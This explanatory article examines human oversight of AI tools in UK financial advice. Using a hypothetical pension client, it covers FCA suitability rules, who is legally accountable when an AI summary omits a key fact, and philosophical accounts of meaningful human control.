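# Human Oversight of AI in Financial Advice: Accountability, Suitability and Adviser Override

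## What is suitable financial advice, and where does AI enter the work?

Human oversight of AI in financial advice means that a qualified person checks, corrects and answers for software-assisted advice on pensions, investments and similar products. Advisers now use AI to summarise years of client records, look for signs that a recommendation does not fit the client, and draft the reports that clients receive. In the UK, the regulated firm the adviser works for is still legally responsible for the advice, and the adviser must still be able to justify it.

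Only 9% of UK consumers use advice of this kind, according to *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers. Firms are adopting AI to raise productivity and cut costs, and it is attractive for financial advice because much of an adviser's work is reading and writing. It is less clear whether the adviser still makes the decision once software has done much of the reading, and the answer depends on what the adviser's work consists of.

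### From the first meeting to the review

The heaviest legal duties apply to a *personal recommendation*. This is advice to a particular person to buy, sell, keep or move a particular investment, which the firm presents as suitable for that person or bases on their circumstances. For example, a firm that tells a 61-year-old to put most of her pension into a fund is making a personal recommendation, while a firm that explains how the fund restricts withdrawals is giving information. The UK now also has an intermediate category, "targeted support", under which a firm may make suggestions to groups of consumers with shared characteristics. Wraight reported in *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions* (2026) that nineteen firms had permission to offer it by December 2026.

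A hypothetical client is 61, with a pension worth £180,000 and £10,000 in cash. Her adviser proposes to move £150,000 of the pension into a fund that restricts withdrawals for five years, until she is 66. She would then have £40,000 within reach before tax, made up of £30,000 in her pension and the £10,000 in cash. According to an old meeting note, she may stop work at 63 and need £60,000 to adapt her home. If she does both, she will be at least £20,000 short. The shortfall would be larger after tax, which is normally due on part of any pension withdrawal, and after her living costs once her salary stopped.

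Like every case, hers begins with the fact-find. The adviser asks about income, spending, savings, debts, family, health and plans, and staff at the firm collect valuations from her pension provider. The adviser also has to establish her attitude to risk, which is how willing she is to accept it, and her capacity for loss, which is how well she could absorb a loss. A client can be relaxed about risk but unable to afford a loss. The two concepts are easy to confuse, and firms do confuse them. In the survey behind the FCA's *Retirement income advice thematic review* (TR24/1, 2024), 866 firms used a risk questionnaire, but only 293 of 960 had a separate process for assessing capacity for loss.

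Research comes next, and in many firms it falls to a paraplanner, a technical specialist who examines the client's existing plans, compares products and usually drafts the report. Much of this work uses a cashflow model, which projects income, spending and savings year by year. Deterministic models use fixed assumptions about growth, while stochastic models produce a range of outcomes. The FCA's survey found the two about equally common, at 401 and 409 firms. The results of both depend on the facts the paraplanner enters. For the invented client, a retirement age of 67 and no large purchases produce a reassuring projection, but with a retirement age of 63 and a £60,000 purchase, her accessible money runs out almost at once.

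The adviser then settles on a recommendation and writes a suitability report explaining to the client why the advice suits her and what its drawbacks are. A compliance team may check the file before the report goes out, or sample files afterwards. If the client pays for ongoing advice, the firm reviews the case at intervals to check whether the recommendation still suits her. However, some firms told the FCA that clients had paid for a review and not received one, and others could not say whether this had happened because they did not measure it or keep the figures centrally.

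The firm must maintain the systems, training and records that these people rely on. Many firms write down a standard approach to retirement cases so that different advisers treat similar clients consistently. The software vendor supplies tools and never meets the client. According to Mills, firms remain responsible for the services they provide when they use somebody else's model. How liability is divided in a particular dispute is a separate legal question.

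### What the rules require

The UK's suitability rules are in two chapters of the FCA's Conduct of Business Sourcebook, or COBS. Chapter 9A covers insurance-based investment products and investment services under MiFID, a regime the UK inherited from the EU. Chapter 9 covers the rest. *COBS 9.2 Assessing suitability* requires a firm to "take reasonable steps to ensure that a personal recommendation" is suitable for its client, and to obtain the necessary information about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation and investment objectives. The information duty in COBS 9A.2 has nearly the same wording.

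Under the FCA's *COBS 9* (2023), information about a client's objectives includes, where relevant, how long she wishes to hold the investment, what it is for and her preferences about risk. Information about her finances includes, where relevant, where her regular income comes from and what assets she has, including liquid ones (those she can quickly turn into cash). The firm must then be satisfied that the recommendation meets her objectives, that she can bear the financial risk, and that she has the experience and knowledge to understand that risk.

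The proposal for the invented client is hard to justify under ordinary suitability rules, which cover holding period, purpose and liquid assets. A five-year restriction fits badly with a possible £60,000 bill in two years. The adviser can see this conflict without a special law about AI, but only if they know about the bill.

The three headings in COBS 9A come from Article 25(2) of MiFID II, the EU's 2014 directive on investment services. That article, in the directive's *Title II Authorisation and Operating Conditions for Investment Firms*, expressly lists the client's ability to bear losses under finances and her risk tolerance under objectives. The more detailed regulation beneath the directive, in *Section 3 Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*, lets a firm assume that a professional client has the necessary experience and knowledge for the products for which she is classified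 as professional. The invented client is a retail client, so her adviser could not assume this.

The UK is about to replace some of these rules. The FCA's *CP26/10* (2026), which was open for consultation from 25 March to 22 May, proposed merging the suitability requirements of COBS 9 and 9A into one set. It also proposed replacing the duty to consider "necessary" information with an expectation that advisers consider "sufficient" information, and replacing the annual suitability review with periodic reviews based on clients' needs. The FCA's *PS26/27* (2026) set out the final rules on 2 December 2026. Apart from one change on commission rebates, which applied immediately, they take effect on 2 June 2027, so advice given before then still falls under the older chapters.

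The main purpose is to encourage "limited scope" advice, a personal recommendation on one decision without a full review of the client's finances. The FCA and Financial Ombudsman Service's *Joint Statement on Limited Scope and Ongoing Advice*, which refers to the changed rules as COBS 9C, explains how the ombudsman, the body that settles complaints between consumers and financial firms, will treat such cases:

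- A firm giving limited scope advice should consider what information is relevant to that advice, and need not collect everything.
- It may not need to assess knowledge and experience if it has reasonably identified that the product's target market includes people with no experience of that type of product.
- It can choose a proportionate way to assess attitude to risk, without complex psychometric tools or detailed questionnaires.
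- Its suitability report can be short, and can point the client back to risk warnings she has already had.
- For ongoing advice, it should use judgement about how often to review suitability, and the ombudsman will look at how it showed that it weighed the client's needs, characteristics and objectives.

If the firm has clearly explained the limited scope and followed the rules, the ombudsman would generally not regard the approach as unfair, but the recommendation must still be suitable.

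These changes matter for software. A blank box in a fact-find is a fair sign of trouble under a rule that leans towards collecting everything, but under the new approach it may be perfectly proper, and somebody has to decide whether it is. Less frequent reviews also give recorded facts longer to go out of date. It seems doubtful that the invented client's adviser could avoid her building plans by defining the job narrowly as a choice of fund. The product's main drawback is that she cannot get at her money, so her likely need for money is relevant however tightly the firm draws the scope.

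### Four kinds of suitability gap

A suitability gap is missing, outdated or contradictory information about the client, or a mismatch between the client and the recommendation. It helps to distinguish these because a program can test for some of them reliably and others hardly at all.

| Gap | How it could arise for the invented client | What a program can test mechanically | What needs judgement |
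|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | The fact-find has no figure for adapting her home | Whether a required field is blank | Whether the blank matters for this advice, and what nobody thought to ask |
| Stale fact | Nobody has confirmed her retirement plans for years | The age of an entry against a set limit | Whether her life has changed since |
| Contradiction | A form gives a later retirement age than the meeting note | Whether two entries for the same fact differ | Which one is right, or whether she is undecided |
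| Mismatch | She may need £60,000 while most of her pension is tied up | Amounts and dates against the fund's terms | Whether she understands and accepts the trade-off |

For this client, a mismatch is the easiest of the four to compute, although it sounds like the hardest. £60,000 is more than £40,000, and 63 comes before 66. A spreadsheet could catch it if somebody had already entered the £60,000 need as a number with a date. In her file, the need is recorded in a sentence in an old note, which says she "may stop work". Turning that into a planning assumption takes judgement. She might have been thinking aloud, have had the building work done already, or have a builder booked. An adviser can find out by asking her, and processing the file cannot replace that.

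Large language models, the kind of AI behind current chatbots, make the table's two right-hand columns harder to separate. Older compliance software could compare only boxes on a form. A language model can read the note, identify that it concerns retirement and compare it with the form. This is a gain, but it is not mechanical testing as the table defines it, because the same check may not give the same result every time. Mills warns that models can answer similar questions differently when the prompt, context or settings vary. The review treats this as tolerable in drafting but harder to justify where firms need consistent treatment and a clear audit trail. A test for blank fields gives consistent results, but it would accept "discussed" as a completed entry under "Retirement plans", even though that does not record what the plans are.

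Some facts the adviser needs are not in the file. If the client had never mentioned her home, neither a program nor a paraplanner could learn of her plan for it from the file. The adviser would have to ask her an open question about the next five years.

### How good are the files without AI?

It is fairer to compare AI-assisted advice with the advice human advisers ordinarily give, which is imperfect, than with perfect advice. The FCA's 2024 review of retirement income advice gives some idea of the ordinary standard. The regulator surveyed 977 firms, then examined the advice models and client files of 24 of them. The review covered advice to people who are starting to draw on their pensions, when mistakes are hard to repair because the client may not be able to go back to work.

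The advice was suitable in 45 (67%) of the files the reviewers could assess. They had concerns about suitability in 7 (11%) and could not reach a full verdict on another 15 (22%) because of what the FCA calls material information gaps. These percentages exclude ten more files that lacked key documents.

Files in the middle category, which have an information gap, may contain good advice that nobody can verify from the paperwork, or bad advice that the missing fact would have exposed. The share of suitable files would be about 90% if all 15 of these files were suitable and 67% if none were. The review therefore doesn't show that a third of the advice was bad, or that only 11% was. The 24 firms were also not a representative sample, so the figures describe those files better than they describe the market.

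Even so, twice as many files failed because information was missing as raised concerns about the advice itself. Human advisers, working without AI, had missed facts like the £60,000 in the invented case. The FCA found files in which nobody had quantified the client's need for a lump sum or stated how long she would need an income. Some files did not explore future changes, such as a partner's retirement or a shift in objectives. Others had no analysis of spending to show the minimum income the client needed, and some left out the state pension. In some, information on file suggested that the client might be vulnerable, but nobody had followed it up.

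The 7 files of concern had different faults, including lost guarantees, penalties, and unnecessary charges or tax. A program might catch some of these if it had the terms of the client's old pension, but often it would not. When the FCA asked the 24 firms for registers of the advice they had given, over half supplied inaccurate or inadequate ones, and software that used these registers would be working from the same errors and gaps. Some registers omitted the name of the old pension provider, which a checker would need in order to know to look for a guarantee. Others had entries that did not match the advice in the file.

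The FCA returned to the subject in 2025 and raised largely the same complaints as in 2024. Boyd (2025), in *UK FCA notes deficiencies in retirement income advice practice*, reported that the regulator warned of deficiencies in gathering and recording information, in risk profiling and in making sure clients' withdrawals were sustainable.

Human advisers often leave things out, which could be a reason either to use AI or to be wary of it. AI tools can process every document consistently, so they may catch these omissions. But a tool given an incomplete file may also produce an incomplete summary, written fluently enough to make the gaps harder to see. Which effect occurs may depend on what is missing. A program that flags a missing spending analysis would have improved some of the files the FCA reviewed, but it would not have helped a client whose adviser never asked about her plans.

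### Where AI enters

Two uses of AI affect suitability most directly. The first is the client summary, an AI-written digest of the client's meetings, letters, forms and holdings. A long-standing client can have many years of this material, and an adviser who is preparing for a meeting or taking over from a colleague who has left may have only an hour to read it. The second is the flag, a software warning that a case may contain a suitability gap. A flag can come from a fixed rule, such as an alert when a fact-find is more than a year old, or from a language model that has read the documents.

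A false flag from the software is a nuisance, but the adviser can look into it and dismiss it. A missed flag, or a fact dropped from a summary, leaves nothing on the screen, so the page looks just like one for a client with no problems. If the flagging software works from the summary and not from the original documents, it can also miss problems because the summary left out the relevant facts.

Mills cites a 2026 global survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in which 81% of financial firms were adopting AI at some level and 40% were at more advanced stages. The most established uses were internal, including process automation, software engineering, data management and knowledge work, the category that best fits client summaries. More than half of respondents were piloting or deploying agentic AI, meaning systems that take steps towards a goal rather than only answering a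 request, though most of that deployment remained limited and under human oversight. The 81% covers financial firms of every kind and any degree of use, so it is a poor guide to how many advisers read AI summaries before seeing clients.

To describe how much of a task AI has taken over, Mills sorts arrangements by what is left for the human to do. The scheme, which draws on Feng and colleagues' *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), has five roles:

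1. As an **operator**, the human uses AI as a tool for a defined task. An adviser who asks for a summary of last year's meetings is an operator.
2. As a **collaborator**, the human plans and acts together with the AI. The adviser and the software might work through several retirement dates, each adjusting the other's figures.
3. As a **consultant**, the human gives guidance while the AI takes the lead in comparing options and recommending one.
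4. As an **approver**, the human authorises key steps that the AI has prepared. Here the software would draft the recommendation and the fund switch, and the adviser would sign them off.
5. As an **observer**, the human sets limits in advance and monitors results while the AI acts continuously, for instance by rebalancing a portfolio.

The name "consultant" can be confusing, since readers would expect the consultant to give the recommendation. Mills is also not quite consistent about the role. In the review's executive summary, the AI recommends "while the human decides", but later the AI leads and the human gives guidance. These are very different jobs for a financial adviser. An adviser who decides is still doing what the suitability rules assume somebody does, but one who only guides a system that leads has given up much of that role, even if the firm's procedures have not changed.

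The risks change as the human's role moves from operator to observer. For an operator, Mills lists concerns about accuracy, evidence and appropriate reliance. As the human becomes a collaborator and then a consultant, they may rely too much on the AI and challenge it too little. With an approver, much depends on how well the firm set permissions and safeguards beforehand. With an observer, no human makes each decision, so the difficulties extend to consent, accountability and redress. Mills does not predict that every use of AI will reach this last stage, and expects few parts of finance to become entirely autonomous.

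Client summaries do not necessarily belong at the safe end of the scale. Mills gives summarising as an example of what AI does for an operator, but that example is a summary of product terms, which the reader can compare with a fairly short original. A client's history is longer, and advisers want a summary so that they can avoid reading it. An adviser's actual role therefore depends on whether they open the source documents and whether they form a view of the client before looking at a draft, which no label shows.

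In the invented case, the AI summary correctly gives the client's age, pension, cash and attitude to risk, but omits the old meeting note. An adviser who works from it sees a 61-year-old with £40,000 available and no known need for the money, and may well think the five-year restriction acceptable. A colleague might read the same summary, wonder why it doesn't mention retirement plans, and ring the client to ask. Officially, both are operators who asked for a summary and then made their own decision.

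## Who is accountable in law when AI helped prepare the advice?

Suppose the invented client moved most of her pension into the restricted fund after her adviser relied on the summary that left out the old meeting note. When she stops work at 63, she finds she is £20,000 short of the cost of adapting her home, and she complains.

Under UK rules, the firm is accountable to the client for the advice, whether or not AI helped prepare it. The adviser, a senior manager and the software vendor may also be accountable, but for different things and mostly not to the client.

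| Who answers | To whom | For what | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | The client and the FCA | An unsuitable recommendation | Compensation, regulatory action |
| The adviser | The firm and the FCA | Lack of skill, care or diligence | Retraining, dismissal, a fine or a ban |
| The senior manager | The FCA | Failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the firm's breach | A fine or a ban |
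| The vendor | The firm | Breaking its contract | Damages, up to any agreed cap |

In a very small firm, one person may be the adviser, the owner and the senior manager. The duties are still separate, and that person can meet one and fail another.

### The client's claim against the firm

The client complains to the firm first, and it normally has eight weeks to reply. If she is unhappy with the answer, she can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, considering the law and the FCA's rules, and a final decision binds the firm if she accepts it. She could go to court instead. Section 138D of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets a private person sue a firm for a loss caused by a breach of many FCA rules, including the suitability rules.

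The Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, is also relevant to her case. According to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), firms should test AI outputs for fairness, suitability and foreseeable harm where AI influences services or communications. A summary tool that omits a client's spending plans seems a foreseeable source of harm. She can't sue for a breach of the Consumer Duty alone, but the ombudsman can take it into account.

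In the EU, Article 54 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, the detailed regulation beneath MiFID II, covers advice that a firm provides wholly or partly through an automated or semi-automated system. The firm must still assess suitability, and its responsibility "shall not be reduced by the use of an electronic system". It is debatable whether a client summary makes the advice partly automated, since the adviser still chose the fund, but if Article 54 does not apply, the firm still has the ordinary suitability duty. In the UK, the suitability duty also falls on the firm, and COBS 9 makes no exception for advice prepared with software.

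It is harder to establish what the firm knew. Firms may generally rely on what clients tell them, and this client may have signed a form giving a later retirement age. COBS 9 removes that protection if the firm is aware that the information is manifestly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete. The EU regulation also removes it if the firm ought to have been aware. The firm might say that nobody working on the case knew about the note because the summary omitted it. That defence is weak under either wording, especially the EU one, because an employee of the firm wrote the note and the firm kept it. It would be odd to treat a firm as unaware of its own records because its software left them out.

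The firm would do better to argue about the facts. The note's wording was only that she "may" stop work. If the adviser had asked her about this before making the recommendation, and she had replied that she would work until 67 and had dropped the building project, the firm would have a good answer to the complaint despite the defective summary. Disclosing in the suitability report that the firm uses AI would help much less, because it gives her no information about whether the fund suits her.

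Compensation normally aims to put the client where she would have been with suitable advice. The £20,000 she is short is still in the fund, so her loss is not simply that amount. If she borrows £20,000 at 9% simple interest until she can withdraw from the fund at 66, three years' interest would cost her £5,400. She may also have lost money if a suitable investment would have grown faster than the restricted fund, and the ombudsman can award something for distress. Her loss excludes any tax she would have paid on the withdrawal anyway.

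She has these routes because a regulated firm advised her. If she had followed the same bad suggestion from a chatbot, she would have had no advice firm to complain about. In the consumer research for the Mills Review, around 26% of people trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and the review found limited awareness that formal routes to recourse would not apply when people relied on these tools.

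### What the adviser answers for

The ombudsman handles complaints against firms, not individual employees. In this dispute the adviser is mainly a witness, and the firm's ability to defend the advice will depend heavily on the adviser's file notes and recollections.

The adviser also has a personal duty under the FCA's individual conduct rules to act with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence. The regulator can fine or ban people for serious breaches, although a single missed note would more often lead to retraining or closer supervision by the firm.

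Whether this adviser was careless depends on the firm's procedures and working conditions as well as the omission. If the firm told advisers to open recent meeting notes before recommending anything illiquid, and this one didn't, the failure is largely personal. The adviser is less to blame if the firm allowed twenty minutes per case, described the summary in training as complete, and archived the originals where advisers could not easily open them. The adviser should still have asked a 61-year-old client when she meant to retire. But any excuse the firm's systems give the adviser also counts against the senior person responsible for those systems.

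### Reasonable steps by a senior manager

The Senior Managers Regime makes named executives answerable for parts of a firm's business. Under section 66A of the 2000 Act, the FCA can act against one of them if it proves that the firm broke a requirement, that the manager was responsible for the relevant part of the business, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. An unsuitable recommendation therefore does not by itself put the manager at fault, and a manager who supervised the tool properly may not be liable even though the firm has to pay the client.

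Some in the industry object that it is unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI systems they do not fully understand. The FCA considers it reasonable to expect some understanding, according to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), which reports both views. It adds that managers have to show they understood and controlled the risks in their area.

The objection has some force against general-purpose models, which even their developers can only partly explain. It has less force here, because a manager can find out how often a model's summaries leave out a planned retirement date without knowing how the model stores information. The manager could take fifty old files, have a paraplanner list the important facts in each, and count how many the software missed. They could also ask what happened after the last complaint. A manager who did neither would find it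 hard to blame the complexity of the technology.

It is less clear how much checking is enough. Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* describes three options the FCA has consulted on for deciding who is accountable for AI. The FCA could create a prescribed responsibility for AI and give it to a senior manager, add AI to existing managers' statements of responsibilities, or issue guidance on what reasonable steps mean in this context. A prescribed responsibility would identify one person, but it could also encourage the executive who runs the advice business to treat the summary tool as someone else's problem, even though its errors lead to unsuitable advice in that executive's own department.

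The Mills Review did not propose replacing the regime, and no firm told it that the accountability model should change. The review agreed that the model still applies, but warned that accountability becomes harder to trace as systems gain autonomy, models change over time and firms depend more on outside providers. Lawyers read the review in much the same way. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects the regime to remain unchanged, with clarification of how it applies to autonomous AI. Freshfields (2026) lists it among several regimes that will come under increasing pressure as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them.

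In the invented client's case, accountability is fairly easy to trace because one adviser made the recommendation and one executive was in charge of advice. The supply of the software is harder to deal with.

### What the firm can recover from the vendor

The client has no contract with the vendor. She could sue it for negligence, but would have to show that it owed her a duty of care, which is difficult when the company never dealt with her and sold its product to professionals. She has little reason to try while the firm can pay.

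What the firm can recover from the vendor depends on the promises in their contract. A promise of 99.9% availability doesn't help if the service was available but produced a bad summary. The firm would need a promise that covers the failure more directly, such as one that the software meets a stated accuracy standard or processes every document in the file. Many software contracts also cap the vendor's liability. In the UK, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 allows courts to disregard some unreasonable limits in standard business terms, but a firm would be unwise to count on that.

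A liability cap matters more for AI than for an ordinary clerical mistake, because one defect can affect many clients. If a paraplanner overlooked one handwritten note and the client lost £5,400, the firm would owe that amount. If the software ignored the notes in a hundred similar files, with the same loss on each, the firm would owe £540,000. If the contract capped the vendor's liability at a year's fees of £12,000, the firm would have to pay the other £528,000 from its own money or its insurance.

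Firms therefore have good reason to examine the tool before they buy it. Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025) recommends thorough due diligence on outside providers and effective oversight of AI-driven processes, partly to reduce the risk of enforcement. But in April 2026 the FCA published findings from its engagement with around 140 financial firms during 2025, and MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reported that firms found it a "challenge" to assess whether suppliers' AI activities fitted their own risk frameworks. The FCA added no new expectations, but by October it was warning of "overreliance" on AI providers, according to Insurance Post's *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers* (2026).

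A small advice firm carries the liability, but it may lack both the staff to test a large vendor's model and the bargaining power to change the vendor's terms. It can still test the tool's output on its own old files without the vendor's cooperation, and it can decline to use the tool where an omission would be expensive.

### How far the regulator has clarified the position

The UK has no AI-specific statute comparable to the EU's AI Act. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the FCA has consistently said that it does not intend to write AI-specific rules and expects firms to use the existing ones. Banks also have a supervisory statement on managing model risk from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises their financial soundness. The statement has been in force since May 2024, and Addleshaw Goddard describes it as having "enforcement bite". It is not addressed to most advice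 firms, because they are regulated only by the FCA.

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury over their approach to AI in finance. It recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance for firms by the end of the year. Firms had welcomed the absence of special rules for AI but struggled to apply the general ones to new situations, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The firms that responded to the Mills Review also asked for clarity rather than a different system.

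On 19 October 2026, the FCA published *AI in financial services*, which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from the regulator's supervision, its contact with industry and its projects helping firms test AI. It concentrates on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep its services running through disruption). Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and be ready to produce evidence that they meet the FCA's expectations.

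Opinions differ on how much this settles. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the paper does little to clarify what the regulator expects, and the headline of Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) refers to an "accountability gap" for senior management. Other lawyers are more worried about what the FCA will do next. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports their prediction that supervision and enforcement will follow failings the FCA has detected at more than 200 financial companies, not all of which are advice firms.

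Both complaints could be right. Examples of good and poor practice can show a manager what to do more of without showing how much is enough, and the FCA can still enforce the underlying rules against a manager who guessed wrong. This uncertainty mostly affects people inside the firm. It has little effect on the client's claim, because she has to prove only that the advice was unsuitable and cost her money, not that the firm governed its AI badly.

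On 24 November 2026, the FCA repeated, this time for agentic AI, that regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, even where the technology blurs the line between regulated and unregulated activity (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026).

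## When is an adviser's responsibility real rather than nominal?

An adviser can be legally accountable for a recommendation without having had much control over it. Suppose two advisers at different firms each receive the invented client's case, with the AI summary that omits the old meeting note and a draft recommendation to put £150,000 into the five-year fund. Both approve the recommendation, but Ruth can open the original notes and has five cases to finish that day, while Colin sees only the summary and has thirty.

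Ruth's responsibility is real, because she had a fair chance to find the problem and stop the plan. Colin's approval is closer to nominal oversight, which exists on paper but is unlikely to change the outcome. Mills concluded that as AI takes on more of the work, firms will need "a clearer account of what human oversight actually involves". Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have been developing such accounts for years, mostly for weapons, vehicles and credit scores.

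### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives the best-known description of Colin's position, based on a study of how people assigned blame after accidents involving automated systems. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation.

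One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The pilots made serious mistakes, but the aircraft's design made them harder to correct. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. At the steepest angles the stall warning stopped, because the computer treated the readings as invalid, and it sounded again whenever a pilot correctly began to lower the nose. American news reports concentrated on the pilots and gave less prominence to the fact that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

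In May 2026, however, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). The conviction came seventeen years after the crash and may not stand, since both companies said they would appeal. Airbus (2026) also pointed out that investigating judges had dismissed the case in 2019.

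Unlike in aviation, a client in financial advice claims against the firm, so Colin does not normally pay her compensation. But his managers can still blame him. If they record the case as adviser error, send him on a course and leave the summary tool unchanged, the next client with an old note in her file faces the same risk.

Elish does not think every automated system has a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not have known about the malfunction unless a patient complained of pain, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. Advisers are more exposed to blame than those technicians because there is nearly always something they could have done, such as ringing the client in Colin's case.

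It can also happen that nobody takes the blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four ways in which responsibility can go missing:

- In a **culpability gap**, everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Colin trusted the summary, the vendor's engineers had never seen a file like this one, and the manager had seen good test results.
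- In a **moral accountability gap**, people cannot explain their own decisions, like a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis. Colin could tell the client little about why the fund suited her beyond what the summary contained.
- In a **public accountability gap**, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. This could matter if the ombudsman used AI to decide her complaint, but it does not concern a private advice firm.
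- In an **active responsibility gap**, people do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. A manager who thinks of the summary tool only as a way to save time is an example.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci acknowledge that large organisations produced gaps like these long before AI. For an advice firm, the gap in active responsibility seems the most serious, because it arises while somebody can still prevent the loss. The client would prefer a suitable investment to possible compensation later.

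Weak control may also make people feel less responsible. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. Professional advisers might react differently. But if Colin comes to feel that his approval makes no difference, he has less reason to look hard for problems.

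### Two accounts of real oversight

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave it a philosophical definition with two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures to respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons of the people who matter. The client's wish to adapt her home is one of those reasons. The software does not have to account for it, because the people in the arrangement can. Ruth's firm can therefore satisfy tracking with a mediocre summary tool, provided that Ruth reads the notes. Nothing in the process at Colin's firm responds to the note, so the firm does not satisfy tracking.

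Tracing requires at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can and cannot do, recognises that others may fairly hold them to account for it, and is capable of meeting that responsibility. It fails when these requirements are split between different people. The vendor's engineers may know that the tool skips scanned handwriting but have no dealings with the client, while Colin cares about the client but does not know that the tool skips it.

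Since one such person is enough, a firm might satisfy tracing through a well-informed executive while its advisers knew nothing about the tool. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, are more useful for judging an individual adviser. They start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have four things:

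1. **Causal power**: they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
2. **Epistemic access**: they know enough about the situation to recognise the risk and know what would reduce it.
3. **Self-control**: they can choose a course of action and follow it through, which is difficult for someone who is exhausted or whose attention has drifted.
4. **Fitting intentions**: they want to reduce the risk.

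On this account, a person is morally responsible if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and their oversight is effective if they also have fitting intentions. A lazy adviser who meets the first three conditions is still responsible for the result, however poor the oversight. An adviser who lacks the facts, as Colin does, is neither responsible nor effective, even if he is conscientious.

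Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave open how much of each condition is enough. Their definition cannot be used to predict how many errors an adviser will catch, which has to be tested in experiments.

### Five questions for an adviser

These ideas are easier to use as five practical questions, because an adviser about to sign a report is unlikely to ask whether they have epistemic access.

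1. **Authority: if I say no, does the recommendation stop?** Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence. A reject button is one if a manager routinely reinstates whatever the adviser rejects. An unattractive option is still a real one, so an adviser who would lose a fee by saying no has the authority to say it.
2. **Information: can I see the facts that would change my mind?** The adviser does not need perfect knowledge, but does need the original records, or at least a reliable way to find out what the summary left out.
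3. **Competence: would I recognise a bad recommendation if I saw one?** Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because it mainly helps people to meet the other conditions. It deserves its own question here because a firm can do something about it. The adviser has to understand both pensions and the tool's usual mistakes, and a qualification in the first is no evidence of the second.
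4. **Time: can I use what I know before I have to sign?** Time pressure can make access to information worthless, and tiredness makes the last case of the day different from the first.
5. **Incentives: what happens to me if I disagree?** An adviser who must write a report after each rejection, but not after each approval, has a reason to approve. There is also a conflict of roles if the adviser is supposed to check the recommendation but earns money only when the client accepts it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) makes the modest claim that satisfying work can encourage good intentions, while accepting that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

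A strong answer to one question doesn't make up for a "no" to another, because an adviser needs both the facts to judge a recommendation and the authority to change it. The firm should answer the questions too, since an adviser may not know what the tool leaves out.

### What the law counts as a human decision

Data protection law addresses the narrower question of whether a human took any real part in the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A firm cannot avoid these restrictions just by adding a human signature. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that EU regulators' 2017 guidelines required meaningful human involvement and "not a token review".

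The penalties can be large. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French data protection authority. Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

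In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that scores people for lenders. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision, even though it comes before the lender's final decision, if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This brought credit bureaus as well as lenders within Article 22 of the GDPR.

The ruling's reasoning could extend to financial advice in the EU. If a vendor's software rated the five-year fund "94% suitable" and the adviser nearly always followed such ratings, a court might treat the rating as the decision. A client summary fits the ruling less well because it contains no verdict on suitability, even though what it leaves out may determine the adviser's decision. UK courts may take the ruling into account but do not have to follow it.

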